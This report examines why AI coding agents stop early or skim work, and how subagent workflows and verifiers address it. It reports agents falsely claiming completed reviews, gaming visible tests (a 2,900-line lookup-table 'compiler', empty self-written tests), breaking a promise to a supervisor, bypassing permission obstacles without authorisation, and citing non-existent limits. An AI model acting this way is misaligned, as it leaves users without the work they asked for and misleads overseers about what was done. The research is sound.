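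### Errors that make further errors more likely

An agent's context also fills up with its own earlier work, including its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate at keeping a running sum as the task went on. To test whether the growing context or the earlier mistakes caused the decline, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn.

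When all the past answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length has an effect. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. But the more wrong answers the researchers put into the history, the worse all the models did, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They hypothesize that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next token, since another error is a likely continuation of a transcript full of errors.

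The same process could lead an agent to skim more and more files. If it glances at file 12 and writes "no issues found", that exchange stays in its context as an example of how it handles a file, and by file 40 it might have dozens of such examples. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment tested wrong sums, not superficial reviews.

Self-conditioning may also affect current agents less. When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every past answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, or that the model may treat each turn afresh because its earlier thoughts are no longer in the context. Claude Fable 5.2 always thinks before it answers, and TecAdmin notes that users cannot turn this off. Where self-conditioning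 does occur, removing old turns from the context reduces it, but telling the model to check its own answers does not fully solve the problem.

Repetition alone doesn't necessarily make a model fail, either. In the same study, from September 2025, GPT-5 could look up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and add them correctly at least 80% of the time. A list of 80 items is much shorter, though reviewing a file is far harder than looking up a number.

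### Drift from the original goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift with a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions gave it one goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. It then received emails and news articles that favoured a different goal, such as profit, but never instructed it to switch goals.

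The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree. With a plain instruction to maximise profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 under pressure to cut emissions. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed almost perfectly on its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in a setup that included a more emphatic instruction.

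In some runs, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. Some of this drift was a failure to act, as when an agent stopped buying the wrong shares but didn't sell those it already held. Drift also coincided with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the context, which resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

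All four models date from 2024. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and uses its own notes to improve its work. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to how far a current model will drift. They also come from a setting designed to pull the agent towards another goal, and reviewing a folder of files usually involves no such pressure.

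A run of millions of tokens doesn't fit in a one-million-token window, so the agent needs compaction or notes to keep going. Anthropic says that when Claude Code compacts a session, the summary keeps details such as design decisions and unresolved bugs, and the agent also keeps the five files it accessed most recently. Compaction leaves fewer tokens competing for attention, but the summary may omit something that turns out to matter later. In the 80-file review, it might omit which files the agent only glanced at. If the summary records only "files 1 to 50 reviewed", nothing in the new context will prompt the agent to go back to those files.

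### Skimmed files and unopened files

These mechanisms plausibly explain some kinds of corner-cutting. An agent may open file 70 and miss a defect because similar code competes for attention, or stop running the tests because the instruction to run them is 200,000 tokens back. If load is the cause, the agent should review the same file less well when it comes seventieth in a run than when it comes fifth. Changing the order of the files between runs would test this directly.

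The effects of a long context don't explain as well why an agent reads only part of each file. Attention can only weigh text in the context, and the unread lines are not there. Weaker attention to an instruction to read everything in full might contribute, but the agent still chose how much of each file to open.

A long context is an even weaker explanation for stopping early with plenty of room left. When Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs, the other 239 were not in its context to distract it, and the user's request was still nearby. The agent that opened 11 of 80 files would have had only about 33,000 tokens in its context. In Anchan and Sen's experiment, a much smaller model with a similar load left out the answer line in 6.5% of its replies. A load of that size might make an agent occasionally forget a formatting rule, but it doesn't explain well why the agent left 69 files unopened.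 Some models hurry to finish when they appear to be running out of context, a habit known as context anxiety, but this is a learned response to the load and can occur while the model can still use everything it has read.

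## Does training teach agents to stop early?

Training probably teaches agents to stop early, but most of the evidence is indirect. Experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model act on what it believes the grader rewards, and that penalising length can make it drop steps it needs. Nobody seems to have run the direct test, which would train agents on long lists of items under either strict or lax checking and compare how many items they complete. Some early stopping also has little to do with training, because a company can cause it by changing the settings around a finished model.

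### What the grader can see

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a person, or another model that reads the result. Anything the grader can't see doesn't affect the score. If the grader reads only the final message, an agent that reviewed 50 files and an agent that falsely claims it did get the same score.

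A small example shows when skipping items pays. Suppose a task has 50 items. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the grader catches no omission and 0 if it catches one, and each item the agent works through costs *c*. Let *q* be the chance that the grader catches an agent that does only 35 items. The expected scores are then:

- all 50 items: 1 − 50*c*
- 35 items: (1 − *q*) − 35*c*

Stopping at 35 items scores higher than the full review when *q*, the chance of being caught, is below 15*c*. At *c* = 0.01, that threshold is 15%. If the chance is 10%, stopping at 35 scores 0.55 and the full review scores 0.50. The shorter runs then score higher on average, so the updates make them more common even if the agent never works this out.

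Whether stopping early raises the agent's score depends heavily on how the grader checks the work. A grader that opened one item at random would catch the 35-item run 30% of the time, twice the threshold. An agent that did *n* items would then score *n* × (0.02 − *c*) on average, so each further item would raise its score as long as the full review was worth doing at all. But if the grader always checks the same five items, and the agent can tell which five, it can skip the other 45 without risk, which raises its score whenever *c* is above zero.

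For training to teach early stopping, doing more work must also carry some penalty. If that penalty, *c*, is zero and the grader never notices omissions, completing 35 items earns the same reward as completing 50, and training favours neither. Developers can add a penalty deliberately by marking down long answers, or accidentally, for instance by capping the length of training runs, so that an agent that works through every item sometimes reaches the cap before it can submit.

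### Guessing the tests

Yuqian Fu, who had been training and evaluating large coding agents, described a version of this in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (2026). The agents reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests of their own, and declared the task done as soon as those passed, leaving edge cases uncovered and the real requirement unmet. On office-style tasks, they guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, returned work that barely met it.

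Fu distinguishes this behavior from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. These agents tampered with nothing and did just enough work to pass the check they expected.

Fu does not report how often the problem occurs, but says that it tends to get worse in larger and more capable models and that its cause is still unclear. Fu favours the explanation of reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The term comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

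Højmark and colleagues took checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers completing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

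The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Copies of the same checkpoint differed only in what they had read about the grader and the leadership, so the widening gap is good evidence that beliefs about the grader had more influence on behavior later in the run. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

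In that experiment, though, the action that satisfied the grader was finishing the task, so it explains early stopping only if we also assume that agents expect a superficial check. The idea that agents consciously cater to a grader also has a weakness. Fu cites work by OpenAI in which, after another capabilities-only training run, the model remarked that it might be under evaluation in 20.6% of alignment tests, up from 2%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, which are closer to ordinary coding tasks. However, a model may not need such thoughts to stop early. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can reliably take actions that earn reward without representing the reward at all. Habitually stopping at the first passing test could be one of those actions.

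The closest thing to a direct demonstration is an experiment from Google DeepMind's MONA project, which Fu also describes. An agent wrote a test and then code to pass it. It learned to write correct but nearly empty tests, such as checking that an empty list gives an empty list, and code that always returned an empty list. The code passed these tests but did very badly on tests the agent had not seen. This is an extreme form of the example of the five known items, because the agent chose what the grader would check.

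*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in finished products. Coding agents were given 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, such as joining two tables in a database, but not tests that combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden tests went much worse. The gap between the two pass rates was wider on bigger projects, and its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the code. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the visible tests.

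That lookup table was a deliberate exploit, but many of the other gaps could come from inability, since making features work together is harder than making each work alone. Project size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which is consistent with inability but doesn't fit Fu's impression that more capable models are worse. Zhao and colleagues measured the behavior of trained agents, so their results can't show that training caused it.

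Other agents keep working long after their tests pass. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first passing self-test, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. These commands made up 42% of the cost of the runs with one harness and 66% with another. *Termination Lag: Coding Agents Solve Early but Stop Late* (2026) also examines what coding agents do after their fix is correct. Both papers concern repairs to existing software, where the required work is usually small. An agent that checks one small repair repeatedly may still skip most of the items on a long list.

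*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes agents with the opposite fault. When they run into an obstacle, such as a source folder they have no permission to change, they keep trying to get round it, sometimes by doing things nobody authorised. The paper proposes that this comes from training, specifically reinforcement learning that rewards patches for passing tests.

An explanation that covers both stopping too early and stopping too late risks explaining nothing unless it predicts when each will happen. It may do so if training rewards passing the visible check. An agent would then keep working while the check fails and stop once it passes, even if other work remains. The extra commands that Qwen3.6-27B ran are evidence against a strict version of this explanation, although an agent that doesn't know exactly which tests the grader will run has a reason to keep checking.

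### Pressure to be brief

Developers often have a reason to attach a cost to each step, since every token takes computing time. The simplest way to do it in training is a length penalty. An experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) used the reward

reward = 1 if the answer is correct (otherwise 0) − 0.005 × number of tokens

on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. After 50 training steps, its answers to school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 on average, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the formula, the average score nevertheless went up, from 0.147 to 0.209. The tokens it saved were worth more than the answers it lost.

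Larger savings need not reduce accuracy as much. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that penalising the length of the whole answer cut reasoning by more than 56% but lowered accuracy by 3.9% on one maths test, because the model removed necessary steps along with redundant ones. In *DLER* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA argue that such losses come from poor optimisation rather than from the penalty itself. With a better training recipe, they cut output by over 70% and beat the accuracy of earlier methods.

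All three experiments used problems with one final answer, which the grader checks. A model that drops a necessary step gets the answer wrong and loses the reward. In a file review where nobody checks for unopened files, a model trained with the same penalty would lose no reward for skipping them, so a training method that is safe for maths might not be safe there.

Commercial developers seldom publish their reward formulas. Moonshot is a partial exception. According to *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), it penalises overly long runs during Kimi K3's reinforcement learning. For other models, the public evidence is mostly expert opinion. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders used to favour longer answers because they looked more thorough, so models learned to write long ones. Long answers are expensive, so developers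 then pushed models to be concise. Singhal thinks that pushing too hard makes models do less than the user asked without saying so.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, similarly told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without much computing "for obvious economic reasons". Bengio calls the resulting laziness reward hacking, using the term more broadly than Fu does. Both accounts are plausible, but neither man cited an experiment.

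Companies can also push a model to be brief after training by lowering its reasoning setting, often called its effort level. In *BABA-Bench*, the lower setting reduced rule-following even more than it reduced the number of completed cases. The share of Gemini 3.7 Flash's runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule fell from 29.8% to 10.6%. For Muse Spark 1.2, that share fell by 27 points, about three times the drop in its completed cases. Each model ran the same cases at both settings, so lower effort alone made the agents less careful.

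### Claude Code in spring 2026

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of AMD published an audit on GitHub of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's thinking. TechRadar quotes Laurenzo's conclusion that Claude Code "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks", and the claim that every senior engineer on the team had had similar experiences. The GitHub user benvanik posted a full analysis with the same figures, titled *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that analysis from logs running from 30 January to 1 April.

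The logs show that the agent increasingly skimped on reading files before it edited them. It read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A script called a stop hook searched the agent's closing messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue", and forced the agent to carry on when it found one. The script had never fired before 8 March, but fired 173 times in 17 days after that date.

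Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The team wrote the stop hook in response to the behaviour, adding each phrase after an incident, so the count of zero beforehand means little. The hook most often caught the agent denying responsibility for a fault, for example by calling it an existing issue, and only 18 catches were for premature stopping. The listed categories add up to 149 catches, not 173. The early period also contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the March period. In March the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to running between five and ten or more, across ten projects, so some of the change could come from differences in the work.

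On 14 April Fortune (2026) linked the wider complaints to a cut in Claude's default effort level, made to economise on tokens. Anthropic gave its own explanation later that month in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which names three separate changes:

| Change | In force | Effect, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
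| A bug that deleted the model's earlier thinking on every turn, once a session had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic says it lowered the effort level because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that medium effort also made users' allowances last longer. Its own tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium effort. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. The bug came from another change meant to save time, which was supposed to clear old thinking once when a user returned to an idle session. Instead, it cleared the thinking again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

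These changes can't account for everything in the audit. The instruction to be brief came two weeks after the logs end, so it can't have caused anything in them, although Nolan's summary features it prominently. More importantly, the decline began before Anthropic changed the effort level. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, about two weeks before that change. By late February, the model's thinking had shrunk by about two thirds, according to the audit's estimate.

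Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that same month, so a change of model may explain part of the early fall. Another possible cause is adaptive thinking, which Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes as letting the model decide on each request whether to think. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code at Anthropic, examined five transcripts from a user. He reported on Hacker News, as bcherny, that every request had used high effort, but that the turns in which the model made things up contained no thinking, while turns with deep thinking were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, and another that it did not help. Anthropic's later explanation doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

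The episode still shows that settings can make an agent careless without any new training. Opus 4.6 was the same model before and after 4 March, and Anthropic says that developers who used it directly through the API rather than Claude Code were unaffected. In the most careful test of the episode, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and found that the instruction to be brief accounted for the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

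### Context anxiety

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed context anxiety when it switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model tracked its own context window and hurried to finish when it estimated that the window was nearly full. It took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even with plenty of room, because it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. These wrong estimates were very precise. A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to stop the model from rushing, so Cognition added another at the end.

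Cognition then found a better fix. It enabled a version of the model with a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. The model behaved normally when it appeared to have plenty of space left. This separates context anxiety from context degradation, because the text stayed within the same limit and only the apparent space changed. However, Cognition published no figures.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic study, *Lost in Context*. They asked six models to solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. A puzzle with *n* disks needs 2^*n* − 1 moves, so the largest, with 12 disks, needs 4,095. All the solutions fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models then read the reasoning and sorted the failures by whether the model gave up, saying the task was too long, or tried and got the answer wrong.

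Giving up accounted for 73.4% of the failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 41.6% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It accounted for only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Cognition had seen the problem. However, the test had models write out one long answer, which is unlike working through a long session with tools, and it would not detect a model that cuts its work short without saying why.

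When a model expressed such worries, it overestimated the tokens it needed by about 24%, and when it didn't, it underestimated them by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that bad estimates lead models to give up. But they asked for the estimates after each attempt, so the worry could equally have affected the estimate. In their last experiment, they trained a model on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about length, and the anxiety fell by more than half. This shows that training can change the anxiety, though not where it came from.

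Anthropic found that compaction alone couldn't keep Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks, and that Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior". Yet Ryan Greenblatt saw Opus 4.5 stop early and cite time limits that didn't exist, so the improvement did not eliminate early stopping. Sonnet 4.6 makes the opposite error from Sonnet 4.5. It tends to underestimate the length of its context, according to *Context Language Models* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.4 made the best estimates of the three models tested.

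The most recent comparison, by Devoto and colleagues in November 2026, gave four models a tool for compacting their own context and warned them when they neared their limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted and carried on, while Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its answer. At small limits, Opus 5.5 also scored worse than when the harness compacted its context automatically, so some of those answers probably came too soon. But Opus 5.5 really was running out of space, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had acted as if it were short of space when it wasn't. Opus 5.5 may also simply have been unfamiliar with the tool.

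The other models had a milder form of the problem. When the researchers removed the instruction to wait until the context was 85% full before compacting, Kimi K3 first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token limit. Devoto and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to economise even when it had plenty of space left, because its training penalised long runs. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about eight points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction. Opus 5.5 compacted even earlier, at 16%, without a comparable loss.

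### How much rests on experiments

The effect of settings has the strongest evidence. *BABA-Bench* changed only the effort level, and Anthropic tested its brevity instruction line by line. Both found that quality fell, though neither measured how many items an agent skips on a long list. Context anxiety has the next strongest evidence, because Cognition's larger context window changed the model's estimate of how much space it had, and training reduced the problem in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. But context anxiety can't explain why an agent stops after opening one of 240 files, when its context window is nearly empty, unless the model has badly misjudged the available space or the length of the task.

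The experiments on length penalties are sound but small. They show models dropping lines of arithmetic, and it is an inference that agents leave files unopened for the same reason. The reward-and-detection account requires a larger inference, because neither experiment behind it involved a long list of items. In one, the MONA agent learned to set itself an empty test. In the other, the o3 checkpoints increasingly acted on their beliefs about the grader.

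Comparisons between finished models suggest that how developers build them affects how early they stop. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, which gave models the same repository-writing tasks, Qwen3-Thinking called "finish" within 100 turns in 49.0% of cases, GPT-5 in 13.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. However, these models differ in size, data and much else besides their rewards. Some early exits also come from mistaken confidence. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 124 runs ended before time ran out, and in 14 of them the agent had earned at least three quarters of the available credit and stopped, apparently believing it had finished.

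A direct test would train copies of one model on 50-item tasks, varying only the share of items that the grader checks at random. If light checking teaches agents to stop early, the copies trained under it should later complete fewer items on new lists but do as well as the others on any item given alone. Adding a small penalty per item should widen the difference. If all the copies completed the same share of items, something else would have to be the cause.

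## How is a large task split among agents, and what is that meant to fix?

The usual design uses an ordinary program to loop through the whole list, keep count, and give each item to its own subagent with a fresh context. A separate verifier checks the work. The loop, the fresh contexts, and the verifier address different causes of corner-cutting. The loop helps most with an agent that opens 11 files but reports opening 80.

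### From a list of files to a report

In late May 2026 Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Code. When a user asks for one, Claude writes a short JavaScript program for the task, and the harness runs it in the background. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives an example that audits the code of a web service for requests it answers without checking who sent them. With the checking step that Anthropic suggests for such audits, a run goes as follows:

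1. One subagent lists the files in the folder and returns their names in a format the program can read.
2. The program goes through the list and starts a subagent for each file, up to 16 at a time by default. Each one gets an instruction to audit its file and sees nothing of the others' work.
3. Each subagent returns its findings. If the program specifies a format, the harness rejects any result that doesn't fit and gives the subagent up to five attempts.
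4. Other subagents try to refute each finding.
5. The program combines the findings that survive, or passes them to a last agent that removes duplicates and ranks them.

Claude Code could already start subagents without such a program. In that case, Claude decides what to delegate next after each result, and every result goes into Claude's context. Claude can stop delegating after 11 files, just as it can stop reading after 11. In a workflow, the program stores the list and the intermediate results, and Claude's context receives only the final answer.

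The program can still miss files. A model lists the files in step 1, and any file it leaves out never gets a subagent. The program can't read the disk, but a user can supply the list when starting a saved workflow. Results can also be lost at the end. If a subagent hits an error it can't recover from, the program receives an empty result, and the last line of Anthropic's example discards empty results. If three of 80 subagents failed like this, the program would return 77 results with no warning. Comparing the number of results with the number of files would reveal the loss.

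OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental feature of its coding agent Codex that makes missing results visible. Codex reads a table with one row per item, starts a worker for each row, and requires each worker to report exactly once. If a worker exits without reporting, Codex marks its row as an error in the table it returns.

Anthropic's harness accepts at most 4,096 items in a single loop. It rejects a longer list with an error because cutting the list short would silently drop work. A run can start at most 1,000 agents in total.

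A more practical limit is the default size guideline that Claude plan for fewer than ten agents unless the prompt calls for more. If Claude followed it on an 80-file review, most subagents would get about nine files each, and each could still open some of its files and skip the rest. A user who wants one subagent per file can ask for that in the prompt.

### What each ingredient is meant to fix

Anthropic intends workflows to fix agentic laziness, goal drift and self-preferential bias, its name for Claude's tendency to favour its own results when asked to judge them. It says all three get worse the longer Claude works in one context window. That may be true of drift, but the agent that opened only one of 240 proofs had a nearly empty context, so a fresh context would not have helped it.

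Giving each subagent a fresh context addresses context degradation. The subagent that reviews file 70 has no more text in its context than the one that reviews file 5. Similar code from 69 other files does not compete for its attention, and its instructions are only a few thousand tokens back. It also has no earlier hasty reviews to imitate and no sign that it is running out of space. In *Subagents*, the programmer Simon Willison considers the main value of a subagent to be that it spares the main agent's context.

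The loop addresses early stopping whatever the cause, because the program starts the next subagent regardless of why the last one stopped. A model may stop because training rewarded short runs or because it has lost its place. Fixing early stopping doesn't require a fresh context for each file, since a harness could also feed the files one by one to a single agent. The loop also doesn't guarantee that a subagent reads its file properly. A subagent could read only the first 20 lines and return a correctly formatted "no issues found", and the program would count the file as done.

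Some tasks have no list to loop over, such as finding all the tests in a project that fail only occasionally. For these, Anthropic suggests looping until done, which means running the search in rounds until, for example, two in a row find nothing new. This is a weaker guarantee than looping over a list, because the search can stop finding things while some remain. If one faulty test is left and each round has a 30% chance of catching it, the next two rounds will both miss it 49% of the time.

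Claude Code's /goal command applies a similar idea to a single agent. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a separate model checks whether the user's completion condition is met each time Claude tries to stop, and sends Claude back to work if it isn't, up to a set number of turns.

A separate verifier is meant to catch false reports, since it did not do the work and has no results of its own to favour. Willison is less convinced that this needs another agent, and thinks the main agent can review its own output perfectly well if it has tokens to spare. Verifiers also take shortcuts, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier without explicit criteria will approve whatever it receives.

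In the audit above, verifiers try to refute each finding, which removes false alarms. But if a subagent skims its file and reports no problems, the verifiers have no finding to refute, so they don't check its work. To catch a false completion report, a verifier has to reopen at least some of the files that were reported to have no problems.

The security company Cloudflare separated these two jobs when it used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its code. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a summary of Cloudflare's account, reports that a single coding agent covered less than 0.1% of a codebase before its context had to be compacted. Cloudflare therefore ran about 50 agents at a time on narrow tasks. One stage of its harness tries to disprove the findings, and another, called "gapfill", requeues areas that got too little attention.

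Verifiers can also check for ignored instructions. Anthropic suggests listing the rules that Claude tends to miss and assigning one verifier to each, so that a rule such as "run the tests after each fix" gets its own check. It also suggests adding a sceptical agent that reviews the rules themselves to limit false alarms.

The largest example Anthropic gives, in *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, combines all three ingredients. Jarred Sumner used workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Hundreds of agents each wrote the Rust version of a Zig file, two reviewers checked every file, and a loop then fixed errors until the program built and its tests ran cleanly. The translation came to about 750,000 lines of Rust, took 11 days from the first commit to the merge, and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. This shows that the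 design can cover a very long list, but not how a single agent would have done or which ingredient mattered most.

### Fifty files in one context or in fifty

Splitting a review also changes how much text the model has to process. Suppose there are 50 files of 4,000 tokens each. A single agent opens one file per call to the model, and every file stays in its context. At each call the model processes everything in the context again, so it handles 4,000 tokens at the first file, 8,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last. The total is

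4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 4,000 × 1,275 = 5,100,000 tokens

With 50 subagents, each processes 1,000 tokens of instructions and one 4,000-token file, which makes 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 tokens in all. If five subagents take ten files each, the result is in between:

| Arrangement | Largest context load (tokens) | Tokens processed in total |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 50 files | 200,000 | 5,100,000 |
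| Five subagents, ten files each | 41,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Fifty subagents, one file each | 5,000 | 250,000 |

The single agent's total grows with the square of the number of files, while the total with one subagent per file grows in proportion to the number of files. With 100 files, the totals would be 20.2 million for the single agent and 500,000 for the subagents.

These figures assume one call per file and no caching, and they exclude the single agent's instructions and everything the models write. If every file took four calls instead of one, both totals would roughly quadruple and the ratio would stay at about 20. But if the single agent opened all 50 files in one call, it would process them once, using 200,000 tokens, which is less than either total.

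Caching also narrows the cost gap. Providers can store the processed form of text and charge less to reuse it. If reused text cost a tenth as much as new text, the single agent's bill would fall to the equivalent of 690,000 tokens, about three times that of the 50 subagents. Claude Code also lets similar subagents share a cache. It starts one first and holds the others back for up to five seconds so that they can reuse the instructions the first has processed.

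Caching makes the long context cheaper but doesn't shorten it, so the single agent still has 200,000 tokens in its context when it reaches the last file. According to Willison, benchmark results are frequently better below that length.

The 250,000 tokens cover only one reading of each file. Adding a verifier for every file, with the same instructions and text, would double the total. Real teams of agents also repeat background information, exchange messages and write summaries. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that they typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task.

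### Where to cut

Anthropic advises dividing a task by the information each part needs, which it calls context-centric decomposition, rather than by role, with one agent to plan, another to write the code, a third to test it and a fourth to review it. In one Anthropic experiment, agents divided by role used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Each handoff also loses information, so the tester, for instance, doesn't know why the code works the way it does. Under Anthropic's approach, the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests, because it already has the information it needs.

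A large task splits well into parts that need to exchange little information. For example, separate agents can research markets in Asia and Europe, or write two parts of a program that communicate only through an agreed interface. A verifier that only runs a test suite can also be a separate agent, because it doesn't need to know how the code was written. Parts that need constant communication, or a shared understanding that must be kept up to date, belong with one agent.

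A subagent is especially useful when it has to read a lot to answer a small question. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer-support agent needs the status of an order. A subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns the 50 to 100 that matter, so the support agent can diagnose the customer's problem without the rest of the history in its context.

Under this rule, a long list of files is better split by file than by type of problem. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample prompt that assigns six agents to one proposed code change, one each for security, code quality, bugs, timing errors, unreliable tests and maintainability, which ensures that no concern goes unexamined. With 80 files, though, each of the six agents would have to read all 80. Each would face the same long context and have the same opportunity to stop early, and the team would pay for six readings.

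Splitting the work by file can also miss defects that involve more than one file. For example, one file may build a database query from user input, assuming that another file has already removed anything dangerous. Each file can look fine to a reviewer who sees only that one. Giving a single subagent all the files that the input passes through would be better, but someone has to work out that path first. Cloudflare's harness deals with some of these defects after the search, in a stage that traces whether code in one repository can reach a flaw in another.

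### Models that write their own loop

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, apply the same idea to a single long input. The harness stores the user's text outside the main model's context, as a variable in a Python session, and gives the model little more than the text's length and how it begins. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it into slices and call a language model on each slice. The code stores the answers in other variables, and the main model sees only the shortened beginning of anything the code prints. The main model can therefore read what it needs without the full text filling its context.

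An ordinary agent that delegates has to write out each subtask in words, so it can delegate only a modest number. A recursive language model can instead write a three-line loop that calls another model a thousand times. By default those calls go to plain models, but the researchers also let the called models run Python sessions and make further calls, up to three levels deep.

The main tests used GPT-5, a model from 2025, with the smaller GPT-5-mini reading the slices. The scores are out of 100:

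| Task | Input length (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | Code, no sub-calls | One level of sub-calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 23,000–4.2 million | 24 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 |
| Classify every entry and combine the results (OOLONG) | 131,000 | 44 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
| Compare nearly every pair of entries (OOLONG-Pairs) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 76 |

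GPT-5 scored zero on the research task because the documents did not fit in its context window. Most of the gain on that task came from moving the text out of the context, which let the model use code to search for the relevant documents. The sub-calls added only about three points.

OOLONG is the task closest to a file review, because the answer depends on nearly every entry. On this task, code without sub-calls did worse than GPT-5 alone. Code can search for keywords but can't judge what an entry means, so Zhang and colleagues saw a gain only when the code called a model to read the entries. With one level of sub-calls, the score was 12 points higher than with GPT-5 alone, or six of the 50 questions, and the average cost rose from 14 to 43 cents per question. The budgets were not equal, so some of the gain may have come from the extra spending.

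The clearest result came from the pairs task, where 1,000 entries would make almost 500,000 pairs, too many for any agent to assign one at a time. OpenCode, a coding agent that ran the same GPT-5 with the text in a file, scored 52 on OOLONG but only 4.8 on the pairs task.

The gains depended on the model's ability to write the code and divide the task. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, made thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. Letting its sub-calls make further calls cut its OOLONG score from 48 to 26, because it often made syntax errors and each level added more. *Recursive Language Models* also tests the method on long reasoning problems, where it lowered GPT-5.2's mathematics score from 26 to 5.6. Adding hints on how to divide the problems raised the score to 32. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the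 work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant sub-calls, long delays and runaway token use.

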